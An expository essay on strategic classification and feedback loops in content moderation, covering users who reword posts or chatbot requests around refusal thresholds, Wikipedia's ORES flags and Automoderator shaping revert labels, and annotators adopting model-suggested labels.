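The users so far only want to get in. On a social network, people may also have a reason to move towards the line from the permitted side, because provocative posts attract attention. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, model users who would like to join a harmful trend, such as election misinformation, without having their posts removed. A user who originally wanted to express x and posts z instead gets

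u(z) = 1[f(z) ≤ 0] · zᵀe − c‖z − x‖²

The first term is the visibility a post gains by following the trend, which has direction e. This term is zero if the filter f removes the post. The second term is the penalty for departing from what the user meant, and it grows with the square of the distance. Without a filter, the best post is x + e/(2c).

With one dimension, e = 1, c = 1 and a filter that removes everything above 0.5, every user would like to post 0.5 above their original position. There are three cases.

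If the preferred post is allowed, the user posts it. Someone at −0.2 posts 0.3.

If the original post is allowed but the version the user would prefer isn't, the user posts at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a user whose original post is at 0.2 and who would prefer 0.7 posts at 0.5. This gives a utility of 0.5 − 0.09 = 0.41, compared with 0.2 for leaving the post unchanged.

A user whose original wording is over the threshold either softens it to the threshold or lets the filter remove the post. A user at 0.9 softens the wording because doing so gains them 0.34. A user at 1.3 would lose more by softening it than they would gain from the post, so they let the filter remove it.

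Everyone who starts between 0 and about 1.2 therefore posts at exactly 0.5. Some of them toned their posts down and others sharpened theirs, and it is no longer possible to tell from the posts who did which.

Ahmadi and colleagues measure distortion as the squared distance between what users meant and what they posted. They count it only for users whose original post was allowed, since they consider it good when users move away from the forbidden side. For the user at 0.2, the filter reduces distortion from 0.25 to 0.09. In their model, a filter never increases distortion and reduces it most when many users are close to the threshold. So they advise platforms to put the threshold where a lot of content is, instead of at the edge.

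But a line through the middle of the users also removes more posts. As their example line moves from one side of an evenly filled disc to the other, the share of posts that survive rises steadily, while the reduction in distortion rises and then falls. They therefore look for the filter that reduces distortion most while limiting how many users would have their preferred post removed. The user at 0.2 counts toward both quantities, because the filter keeps her closer to what she meant but stops her from posting what she wanted. Finding the best filter under such a limit is NP-hard even when the boundary is a straight line, so they use an approximate method, which they tried on 500 synthetic posts.

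One paper on moderating user content optimizes distortion and speech instead of accuracy, on the grounds that user content has "no ground-truth labels". In *Strategic Classification*, by contrast, the whole payoff of Jury, the player who chooses the classifier, depends on a correct answer existing. The moderation method still requires judgment, because it needs posts that users haven't yet adjusted. The paper suggests obtaining these by removing content that violates the guidelines, but someone would have to decide what violates them. A post adjusted to score 0.5 is within the rules, so it would stay in the supposedly clean data.

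### The pile at the line

Both models predict that requests or posts will bunch at the threshold, and the company then trains on them. Suppose 1,000 chatbot requests have initial scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.6, and each user is willing to reword a request enough to lower its score by up to 0.2. The 200 requests that began between 0.6 and 0.8 now score 0.6. The log contains 600 unchanged permitted requests, 200 forbidden requests at 0.6, none between 0.6 and 0.8, and 200 more forbidden requests above 0.8.

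The new labels depend on what the reviewers know. If they see only the final text, the reworded requests look like any other borderline but permitted requests, so they accept them. The share they mark unacceptable falls from 40% to 20% only because users changed their wording, and the classifier appears to make no mistakes. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 would fit these labels equally well. If the company picks 0.7 for the next version to reduce over-refusal, users whose original requests scored as high as 0.9 will get in by rewording them.

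Suppose instead that reviewers can somehow tell what each person wanted, and mark all 200 reworded requests unacceptable. Lowering the threshold to 0.59 would have caught all of them and blocked 10 honest requests, so the error rate on the log would be 1%. But once the company deploys the new threshold, people reword their requests to score 0.59, everyone whose original wording scored up to 0.79 gets in, and the error rate is 19%. The company can repeat this many times, and each new version will look like a big improvement when tested on the old log.

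The company stops tightening the threshold at 0.5. By then the pile of reworded requests consists of 100 honest ones that began between 0.5 and 0.6 and 100 forbidden ones that began between 0.6 and 0.7, so refusing the pile would block as many honest requests as forbidden ones. This threshold is performatively stable, with an error rate of 10%. The performatively optimal threshold is 0.4, where the error rate would be zero, but the company would never find it by refitting to its own log.

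*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) defines Stackelberg regret. Unlike the ordinary regret discussed earlier, it judges the best single classifier on the records that people would have produced in response to that classifier. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) proves that in the worst cases a company that does well by one measure must do badly by the other. In the example, a company that stays at 0.5 has no ordinary regret, since nothing else would have fitted its log better, but it makes 100 more mistakes per 1,000 requests than it would have made at 0.4.

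Still, the stable threshold has a lower social burden than the optimum, 0.04 compared with 0.17. Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Nash equilibria, the thresholds at which both sides are already responding as well as they can to each other, form a range that ends at the threshold most resistant to gaming. Every other threshold in the range places a smaller burden on honest people.

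### Rules that users have to guess

Companies rarely publish their classifiers, partly to prevent gaming. *Strategic Classification* warns that secrecy is hard to maintain, since details leak and outsiders can learn a lot by watching which inputs the classifier accepts. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study users who must infer the rule from such observations. They define the price of opacity as the classifier's error when users respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error when they know the rule.

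Suppose the company has secretly tightened its threshold to 0.4 because it expects users to reword, and users believe the threshold is 0.5. Someone at 0.45 changes nothing, and someone at 0.55 rewords to 0.5. The chatbot refuses both, although each could have reworded enough to reach 0.4. Only people who were originally at or below 0.4 get through, so the error rises from zero to 20%, and everyone wrongly refused is honest. The users' guess was wrong about only a tenth of possible requests, but the error is twice that because people who reword stop at 0.5, which they wrongly believe the chatbot will accept.

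Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome depends on whether they know the classifier's rule the "enlargement set". They prove that everyone in this set would be accepted if they knew the rule and rejected if they had to guess it. If the set's share of the population is more than twice the classifier's error rate when the rule is public, keeping the rule secret makes the classifier less accurate overall.

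Secrecy can also reduce errors. If the company had left its threshold at 0.6 and nobody knew enough to reword, it would make no mistakes, compared with an error rate of 20% if everyone knew. Ghalme and colleagues accept that secrecy can help, but they mainly warn against a company making its rule strict because it expects gaming and then hiding the information that honest people would need to pass.

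One experiment used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending website, and simulated applicants who learned the approval rule from a sample of earlier decisions. Compared with applicants knowing the rule, this raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. Among deserving applicants who would have been approved if they had known the rule, roughly half were rejected when they had seen very few decisions.

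Prosper also had a social network, so the researchers could simulate what people would learn from their own contacts. One woman's original application qualified for a loan. But nearly all her contacts had been turned down, so she changed it, and the changes made the classifier reject her. The newsletter writer who deleted "imitate" made a similar mistake after a single refusal.

### Retraining faster than users learn

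Publishing a rule first makes the designer the leader only if the rule stays in place long enough for people to respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that whoever adapts more slowly is the leader. If a company keeps a spam filter for months, spammers have time to adjust to it. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them, because they have to choose messages that will do well after the filter has reacted.

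In a report cited by Zrnic and colleagues, ride-hailing drivers acted first and the pricing algorithm responded. The drivers logged off together so that the algorithm would detect a shortage, then came back when fares had risen.

In some standard models, both the company and its users do at least as well when users lead. In one of them, a company predicts an outcome by linear regression, and users can shift their features by up to a fixed amount B to raise their predicted outcome. Users who follow shift by the full B. Users who lead shift by no more than 1, because beyond that the retrained model gives the feature so little weight that further effort lowers their result. With B = 2 and a true effect of size 1, having users lead rather than follow reduces the company's avoidable loss from 0.4 to 0.25. It also raises the users' average gain from 0.4 to 0.5, even though they shift their features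 half as far.

Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a common classification method, and confirm it in simulations. It is less clear whether the result applies to moderation. Their model treats all users as one player who can decide to hold back. A single fraudster has no reason to, since one extra disguise won't affect the next version of the filter, and the drivers had to organize. The correct labels also never change in these models, so the retrained classifier always has reliable labels to learn from. If a moderation company retrained more often on labels from reviewers who see only the final text, its classifier would learn to accept disguised text sooner.

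Users also learn at different speeds. People who run scams for a living may test a chatbot every day, while the newsletter writer asks about fake accounts twice a year. A company that retrains its classifier monthly might adapt more slowly than the scammers but faster than she does.

### How many people actually reword?

Most of these results depend on users who at least partly understand the rule and respond to it sensibly. Milli and colleagues call perfect responses unlikely in practice. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations, which suggests that people learn to do this gradually and from each other. They advise starting with the ordinary threshold and tightening it as users learn. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds that even a public rule may be too complicated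 to understand, and that people can misjudge it because of their biases.

In the threshold example, suppose only half of the honest users and half of the dishonest users reword their requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the chatbot wrongly answers 100 at a threshold of 0.6 and wrongly refuses 100 at 0.4. Between those thresholds, the total number of errors stays at 100 and only the mix changes. If fewer than half of users reword, lowering the threshold makes the classifier less accurate, so the company would do best to leave it at 0.6.

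Dishonest users probably reword more often than honest ones, because someone who needs a forbidden answer has more reason to learn the rule than someone with a passing question. If every dishonest user rewords but only one honest user in five does, tightening the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 stops 200 forbidden requests and blocks 160 permitted ones. The company's accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, and all of its remaining mistakes are refusals of honest users.

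These proportions are guesses, and the theory can't provide better ones. The experiments described here used real loan applications, credit scores and spam reviews, but simulated each person's response with a formula. Later sections cover records of what people did after a warning on Twitter or a refusal from a chatbot. Those records are a better guide to how many people reword their messages, and to whether they move towards the threshold or send the same thing again.

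## Wikipedia: reviewers who see the classifier's flag

Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit and of who undid it, so researchers can measure how much a classifier's flag changes what reviewers do. Volunteers called patrollers check recent edits for vandalism and mistakes, and can revert a bad edit by restoring an earlier version of the page.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A system called ORES gave each edit a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the edit was damaging. Patrollers who had switched on the RCFilters interface saw a coloured dot next to edits that scored above certain thresholds. Yellow stood for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". A person still decided whether to revert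 the edit.

### Edits on either side of a line

Patrollers revert flagged edits more often than unflagged ones, but they would do so even if nobody looked at the flags, because ORES flags the edits that look worse. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing only cases close to a cutoff. Suppose a school gives extra lessons to every pupil who scores below 50 in an exam. Pupils who score 49 and 51 are about equally good, so if those with 49 do clearly better the following year, the lessons are the likely reason.

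In the same way, an edit that scores just above an RCFilters threshold has a flag, while an almost identical edit just below doesn't. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. Even in such a narrow band, higher scores go with slightly more reverts, so the researchers fitted a separate slope on each side and measured the gap at the threshold. If s is the score, c the threshold and p the probability of a revert, their model is

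log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b(s − c) + τF + d(s − c)F

where F is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The constant a varies between language editions, b is the slope below the threshold, and d is the change in slope above it. At the threshold itself s − c is zero, so τ is all that separates a flagged edit from an unflagged one. For "maybe damaging", τ was 1.23, which means that the flag multiplied the odds of a revert by e^1.23, or about 3.4. An edit with a 5.65% chance of a revert has odds of about 0.06. Multiplying by 3.4 gives odds of about 0.2, which is a 17% chance.

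The method fails if editors can choose which side of the threshold their edits fall on. If vandals adjusted their edits until they just passed, as the users in the strategic classification examples did, many edits would score just below the threshold, and edits on the two sides would no longer be alike. The developers of ORES and RCFilters thought this very unlikely to be common. The method also fails if something else changes at the same score, as happens at the top threshold, where bots on some language editions revert edits automatically, so the jump there isn't purely a human reaction.

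### How much the flags changed

The study counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its editor restored an earlier version within 48 hours. The ranges below are 95% intervals for English Wikipedia. The last column is calculated from their midpoints.

| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Just above | Share of the reverts just above that the flag accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
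| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% | About two thirds |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% | Just under half |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% | Just under a tenth |

These are large effects. The leaning reviewers in the coin example responded gradually to changes in the score, whereas the patrollers here changed their behaviour abruptly at a threshold chosen more or less arbitrarily. The yellow flag multiplied the odds most, although RCFilters hides it by default. For patrollers who had switched it on, an edit just below the "likely damaging" threshold already had a yellow dot, so the jump there measures the effect of changing the dot from yellow to orange.

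The chance that an edit just below a threshold is reverted may also differ from what it would have been without RCFilters. Patrollers have limited time, and if the flags draw them to edits just above the threshold, they may spend less time on edits just below it. The flags would then lower the revert rate below the threshold as well as raise it above. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare reverts before and after ORES was introduced, but revert rates varied too much over time for them to isolate an effect.

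### Attention or deference?

A jump in reverts might mean that flags help patrollers find damage they would have missed. It might also mean that patrollers trust the flag and revert edits they would otherwise have accepted.

The chance that an edit is reverted is the chance that a patroller looks at it, multiplied by the chance that a patroller who looks decides to revert it. Suppose patrollers look at half of the edits just below the "likely damaging" threshold and revert half of those, so 25% are reverted. The flag could raise that rate to 47% either by making patrollers look at 94% of edits while still reverting half of what they see, or by making them revert 94% of what they see while still looking at half of the edits. Wikipedia's records show the reverts, but not which edits a patroller opened and left alone, so both explanations fit.

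Attention and deference are both reviewer effects, but they have opposite implications for the labels, so a reviewer effect isn't always an error. An edit that nobody opened and an edit that a patroller checked and approved are both recorded as "not reverted". If the flag works through attention, patrollers check some edits they would otherwise not have opened, and the labels improve. If it works through deference, patrollers partly copy ORES, and the labels become less independent of it.

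The study's results by editor group provide some evidence that the flag works by drawing patrollers' attention to edits. Patrollers can see whether an editor has an account, and people who edit without one have a reputation for vandalism. At "likely damaging", the flag raised the average chance of a revert from 33.5% to 50.2% for unregistered editors and from 15.5% to 44.5% for registered ones. At "maybe damaging", it raised the chance from 13.5% to 19.2% for unregistered editors and from 4.6% to 14.3% for registered ones.

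One would expect this if patrollers had been watching unregistered editors closely and overlooking bad edits by registered editors. ORES also tends to overestimate the damage done by unregistered editors, so at the same score their edits were probably less harmful on average, yet below the threshold patrollers reverted them more than twice as often as registered editors' edits. But patrollers could also produce a similar pattern by deferring to the flag, if they usually give registered editors the benefit of the doubt and stop doing so when an edit is flagged. At the top threshold, where some bots act, the flag had a somewhat larger effect on unregistered editors.

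The results for user pages fit the attention explanation less well. A user page is a profile that most committed editors create early on, and RCFilters shows whether a registered editor has one. If flags mainly exposed damage by people whom patrollers trusted, they should have had more effect on editors with user pages. But the "maybe damaging" flag had less effect on them, raising the chance of a revert from 4% to 7.4%, compared with 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without user pages. Perhaps patrollers open the flagged edit, see an established editor's name and let it stand.

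TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that patrollers never discriminated much against people without user pages, and that ORES is biased against these people. They found no difference between the two groups at the higher thresholds, but they had little data there. Near the "very likely damaging" threshold, only 687 of almost 394,000 edits came from registered editors with a user page.

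There is also reason for some caution about the sizes of all these effects. The researchers fitted separate models to each group, and at "maybe damaging" the overall jump of about 11.6 percentage points is larger than the jump for either registered or unregistered editors.

### Reverts that nobody contests

If flags led patrollers to revert many good edits, other people might undo those reverts. TeBlunthuis and colleagues called a revert controversial if someone other than the original editor or the reverter undid it. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that were controversial fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging". The interval for the change at "likely damaging", in percentage points, includes a slight rise. For editors without user pages, the researchers found no effect at any threshold.

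They took the decline in the share of reverts that were contested as evidence that flags reduce wrongful reverts, but flags also increase the number of reverts. Out of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the "likely damaging" threshold, patrollers revert about 335, and third parties contest about 10 of those reverts. Just above the threshold, patrollers revert about 502, and third parties contest about 14. An editor's risk of a contested revert therefore goes up, even though each revert is slightly less likely to be contested. Third parties contest only about 2% of the additional 167 reverts, however, so the flags don't seem to cause many obviously bad ones.

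A revert that nobody contests may still be wrong. It counts as contested only if a third person notices it, disagrees and undoes it, and some articles have few regular readers. The original editor has the best reason to object, but their objections don't count in this measure, and they may have stopped editing. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite earlier research in which newcomers were less likely to keep contributing after someone removed their work. A mistaken revert can therefore leave a wrong label and also cause a composition shift by driving away people who make well-meant but clumsy edits.

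The third person may also be using RCFilters. If one volunteer reverts a borderline edit because of its orange dot, the third person might accept the revert for the same reason. Such deference would reduce objections, so the small decline in controversial reverts also fits both explanations. A better test would show volunteers edits from both sides of the threshold, with the flags hidden, and ask which ones are damaging. If these volunteers also considered most of the additional reverted edits damaging, the flag was mainly directing attention.

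### From reverts to training data

ORES learned partly from labels by volunteers, who marked edits as damaging or not in an interface that hid signals such as whether the editor had an account. The developers also added edits by established editors, which they assumed weren't damaging.

ORES's successor learned from what people did to edits during ordinary patrolling. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to estimate whether someone will revert an edit. The researchers used about 8.6 million edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022, of which about 8% had been reverted.

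They left out edits by bots and edits that created new pages. To reduce noise from edit wars, they also left out any revert that the next edit undid. But bots such as ClueBot NG use machine learning to revert vandalism automatically, and leaving out a bot's own edits doesn't remove the human edits it reverted. The paper doesn't describe excluding those edits, or edits that a person reverted after seeing a flag. ORES was still the main tool for assessing edits at the time, so its flags very likely influenced some of the labels, but neither paper measures how many.

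Trokhymovych and colleagues also used reverts from the following week to test the model. Given a random reverted edit and a random unreverted one, their best version ranked the reverted edit higher 88% of the time, compared with 84% for ORES. The new model had an advantage because it was trained to predict reverts, whereas ORES was trained to predict damage. ORES may have had a different advantage, because its own flags had probably caused some of the reverts in the test. The test therefore can't show which model is better at finding damage.

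The same issue affects their measure of bias. People reverted unregistered editors' edits 7.93 times as often as registered editors' edits in the test data. ORES predicted reverts 20 times as often for unregistered editors, and the new model 9.5 times as often. The researchers considered a model less biased if its ratio was closer to 7.93, but that target depends partly on flags. TeBlunthuis and colleagues estimate that patrollers reverted unregistered editors' edits 2.9 times as often as registered editors' edits just below the "maybe damaging" threshold, but only 1.3 times as often just above it.

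### How a new model could learn the old threshold

Patrollers revert about 250 of every 1,000 edits just below the old "likely damaging" threshold and about 470 of every 1,000 just above it, even though the two groups are almost equally damaging. If a new model has enough information to tell the groups apart, it will learn to predict a 25% chance of a revert for the first and 47% for the second. As long as patrollers keep seeing the old flags, new reverts will match both predictions.

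Suppose the designers now replace the old flags and flag every edit with a predicted chance of being reverted above 40%. They will flag the same 1,000 edits as before, as they would with any cutoff between 25% and 47%. If patrollers respond to the new flags as they did to the old ones, they will again revert 250 of the unflagged edits and 470 of the flagged ones. The model is then performatively stable, and it keeps the arbitrary line that the old system drew.

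A new model would probably learn the old threshold only approximately, because the RCFilters thresholds differed between languages and changed over time, and the model of Trokhymovych and colleagues uses different information from ORES. In the extreme case, the new model can't distinguish edits just above the old threshold from those just below it, and predicts a 36% chance of a revert for all 2,000. If the designers flag everything above 30%, patrollers will also see flags on the 1,000 edits that used to be just below the threshold. Reverts would then rise from 720 to 940, because the flag would now lead patrollers to revert more of those edits too.

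All of this is inferred from the size of the jumps, and neither study tested it. A regression discontinuity analysis could, using the new model's score as the outcome. The quality of edits doesn't change suddenly at an old ORES threshold, so the new model's scores shouldn't either. A jump there would mean the model had learned the threshold. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, logged the scores ORES gave at the time, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues used that log in their study.

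Reverts can also determine where a new threshold goes. The Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* covers a list of risky edits for patrollers on Wikipedias that had no ORES damage model. Using edits from August 2024 to September 2025, engineers set each Wikipedia's threshold so that 15% of unreverted edits would score above it and count as false positives. On German Wikipedia, 595,140 edits scored above the threshold, and people had reverted 108,265 of them. The other 486,875 counted as false positives, including any damaging edits that nobody had noticed.

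Suppose this list now leads patrollers to revert a tenth of those 486,875 edits. The false positive rate would fall from 15% to 13.7%, and the share of listed edits that end in a revert would rise from 18% to 26%, so the model would appear to have improved even though its scores had not changed. If the engineers then lowered the threshold to restore the 15% rate, patrollers would see more edits. The one-tenth figure is invented, but the jumps on other Wikipedias make some reaction plausible.

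### When the software reverts the edit itself

Automoderator, a newer Wikimedia tool, automatically reverts edits with a high enough revert-risk score. Each Wikipedia community decides whether to use it. By November 2025, it was running on at least eight Wikipedias, including the Spanish, Chinese and Turkish ones, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*. Ukrainian Wikipedia had switched it off after reviewing its false positives.

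Until then Automoderator had used a model that doesn't analyse the language of an edit. The Foundation planned to offer the multilingual model as an alternative, with thresholds between 0.85 and 1. It advised communities to start with a high threshold, such as 0.99, and lower it as they checked for mistakes. It postponed the release from November 2025 to January 2026 at the earliest. On an undated page, the Foundation describes the multilingual model as supported on several Wikipedias that rely on older anti-vandalism bots, and proposes discussing a switch with them. Automoderator had already replaced one such bot, SeroBOT. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Fix unexpected log-only logs in Automoderator* shows that developers were still maintaining the tool in May 2026.

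If engineers train a later model on Automoderator's reverts, its labels will be an earlier model's decisions, with no human judgment in between. Suppose people would have reverted 80 of 100 edits just above Automoderator's threshold, but Automoderator reverts all 100. If people then restore three, about the rate at which third parties contested human reverts, at least 17 edits that people would have left alone are still labeled "reverted". Some of those 17 may be damage that patrollers would have missed. But the next model would learn that people object to almost everything above the threshold, which nobody has established.

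People can still correct Automoderator. Its code, in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Code Coverage*, makes it skip edits that undo one of its own reverts, so it shouldn't revert an edit again after someone restores it. This only helps if somebody checks its reverts. The Wikimedia Foundation has also considered how to support Automoderator on the many Wikipedias with very few active patrollers, where a mistaken revert would probably be more likely to stay.

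It isn't clear whether Automoderator's reverts have already entered any training data. They can't have affected the model of Trokhymovych and colleagues, whose data predate the tool. They may have affected the thresholds for the new list of risky edits, because that calculation included Vietnamese Wikipedia, which was using Automoderator by November 2025. The published log shows that engineers removed duplicates and edits that were themselves reverts, but it doesn't show them removing edits that a bot had reverted.

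Engineers now have better records for separating these cases. The Foundation has kept revert-risk scores since October 2025, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*, and in July 2026 it also began publishing them for Wikidata, its database of structured facts. With the scores and a record of each community's threshold, engineers could find the edits that Automoderator would have reverted and check who actually reverted them. Deleting Automoderator's reverts from the training data would remove many of the clearest cases of vandalism. Edits made while a community used Automoderator's log-only mode, which records its decisions without carrying them out, would be more useful because people could still decide what to do with the highest-scoring edits.

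## Annotators who see a model's suggested label

The Wikipedia researchers had to work with flags that were already in place. In an annotation experiment, researchers can show one group texts with a model's suggested labels and another group the same texts without them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment of this kind with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations.

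### The experiment

The main dataset was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Annotators ticked every label that applied from a list of 20. One label was for speakers who mistrusted the vaccine, and another was for speakers whose family or friends had influenced a health decision. The task was subjective, and annotators' agreement in a preliminary test was low to medium, depending on the label.

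A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen. One group saw them listed as "Suggested tags", another saw the same list described as coming from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted in the form. The researchers repeated the "Suggested tags" condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1, and with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston about local problems such as housing. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

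The suggestions didn't save time, though the researchers had expected them to. On the New York quotes, the control group took 54 seconds per quote, and the groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79. Those groups may have spent some of the extra time answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on simple comprehension checks.

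They also took most of the suggestions. The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that annotators chose too.

| Number of the five annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover all three ways of showing the suggestions, so telling people the labels came from AI made little difference. If the control group shows what the others would have done unaided, majorities adopted roughly 70–80% of the suggestions they would otherwise have left out. Llama's suggestions had a somewhat weaker effect, and majorities chose 65% of them.

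This changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. In the control group, majorities found only four quotes in which someone had based a health decision on data. Majorities of annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions in a plain list found 19. A health department using the second set of labels might put much more effort into publishing statistics.

Some of the additional labels may have been correct. With 20 labels to consider for every quote, people in the control group probably overlooked a few that a suggestion could have reminded them of. As with Wikipedia's flags, the results don't show whether the suggestions drew people's attention to labels they would have missed or whether people simply deferred to them. There were also no expert labels to check which group was right.

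### Testing a model on labels it helped to make

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same model answers against both sets of labels, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's corresponding scores were 0.44 and 0.79. For one label, about health education by community organizations, GPT-4's scores were 0.20 and 0.76.

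A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose unaided annotators agree with a model on 60 of 100 items. If they see its suggestions and adopt half of those they would have disagreed with, another 20 labels match, and measured agreement rises to 80%. If a is the agreement without suggestions and r is the share of disagreements in which annotators adopt the suggestion, then

measured agreement = a + r(1 − a)

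A company that knows only that annotators' labels match the model's suggestions on 80% of items can't tell how often the annotators would have agreed with the model without seeing its suggestions. The figure would be the same if they would have agreed on 80% of items and never adopted a suggestion they disagreed with, or if they would have agreed on only 20% and adopted the suggestion on three quarters of the rest.

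Old labels can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a new model agrees with unaided annotators on 50 of the 60 items where the old model did, and on 20 of the other 40, for a total of 70 out of 100. If every item is either acceptable or unacceptable, the new model must give the same label as the old one on the remaining 20 of those 40. The annotators adopted the old model's suggestion on half of each group of 20, so the new model matches 10 labels in each. It matches 70 labels in total, and the old model matches 80, so a team that trusted this test would keep the old model.

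Using another model as the judge wouldn't necessarily help. Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama at 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above either model's score against labels from unaided people. The two models seem to share some labeling tendencies that the annotators don't.

### Borderline requests

Without a suggested label, six of ten reviewers might accept the newsletter writer's question about fake celebrity accounts and four might reject it. If the classifier suggests "unacceptable" and half of the six adopt that label, the result is seven to three against her. If it suggests "acceptable" and half of the four adopt that label, the result is eight to two in her favour. In both cases the reviewers look more certain than they were, and the classifier's suggestion determines the majority label.

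The four objections were useful despite being in the minority. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that when a language model disagrees with a human coder, human coders often disagree with each other about the same text. Clarifying a vague codebook substantially reduced disagreement among people and among sufficiently capable models. Disagreement between reviewers can therefore be a sign that a rule needs rewriting.

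A company with five reviewers per item might send every three-to-two split to its policy team. If 60% of all reviewers would accept a request, five reviewers chosen at random split three to two about 58% of the time. If seeing the model suggest "acceptable" raises that share to 80%, they split three to two only about 26% of the time, and the policy team receives fewer than half as many of these doubtful requests.

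### Would trained reviewers do the same?

The annotators in the experiment were crowdworkers without policy training, and Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might rely less on suggestions. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate ‘toxic’ online content* describes substantial differences in how 863 ordinary users, professional moderators and an AI-assisted system judged the same comments.

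*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence from professionals, and its results are encouraging. It tested assistance in a live queue at Google, where trained raters review user reports. For two weeks, raters who had opted in saw highlighted keywords that explained a language model's verdict. Compared with their previous two weeks, the share of violations they caught rose by 9 percentage points and the share of their "violation" verdicts that were correct rose by 11 points, but they worked no faster.

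The raters had volunteered, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out practice or a change in the reports as explanations for the result. Google's existing quality checks supplied the correct answers, so the result also depends on how independent those checks were of the highlights. But the raters saw highlighted parts of the text, which may be safer than a suggested label. Thomas and colleagues warn that assistance could bias raters towards agreeing with the model.

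Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) compared ways of assisting crowdworkers who judged whether a chatbot's sentences were accurate. On the 280 sentences about which the assisting model was least confident, unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the model's search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they were not significantly more accurate than unaided people, because they did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong.

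By a later round, the same pool of workers had gained practice, and their accuracy without help on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing workers everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than working alone. Although these experienced workers weren't professional fact-checkers, a suggested label may help a skilled moderator less and harm their accuracy more.

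People don't always follow a model's suggested label, though. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw how one demographic group had labelled each conversation. With only that information, 49.8% of judgments were correct. Adding a model's direct prediction barely changed this (48.2%), while adding cues that the group tended to miss raised it to 60.9%. But "correct" meant matching the majority of the dataset's annotators, and the researchers had trained their model to find cues that help predict that majority. The higher score may reflect better attention to toxic passages, but it also means that people's judgments moved towards the majority view.

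People accept bad suggestions even when the task isn't subjective. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could recognize only by understanding the task's rules. Mistakes about a moderation policy are probably closer to the second kind. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

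They also rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct figure afterwards. This hardly affected overall accuracy, because although they let more wrong suggestions through, they rejected fewer correct ones. Moderation software could likewise make disagreeing more work than agreeing if it asks for a written reason only when a reviewer overrules the classifier.

Other studies found that annotators can benefit from a model's suggestions and still correct its mistakes. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), groups who saw suggestions agreed more with each other and were more accurate, and they still rejected many of the model's mistakes. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts corrected model errors but took less initiative themselves. A moderator who works this way could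 reliably dismiss false alarms but miss violations that the classifier hadn't flagged.

### Asking for the label first

A moderation company can ask reviewers for their own label, record it, and only then show the classifier's suggestion. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) used this order in an experiment with images, where participants could switch to the AI's answer after giving their own. The company could act on a reviewer's second label but train and test the classifier on the first. Comparing the two labels would also show which suggestions reviewers adopted.

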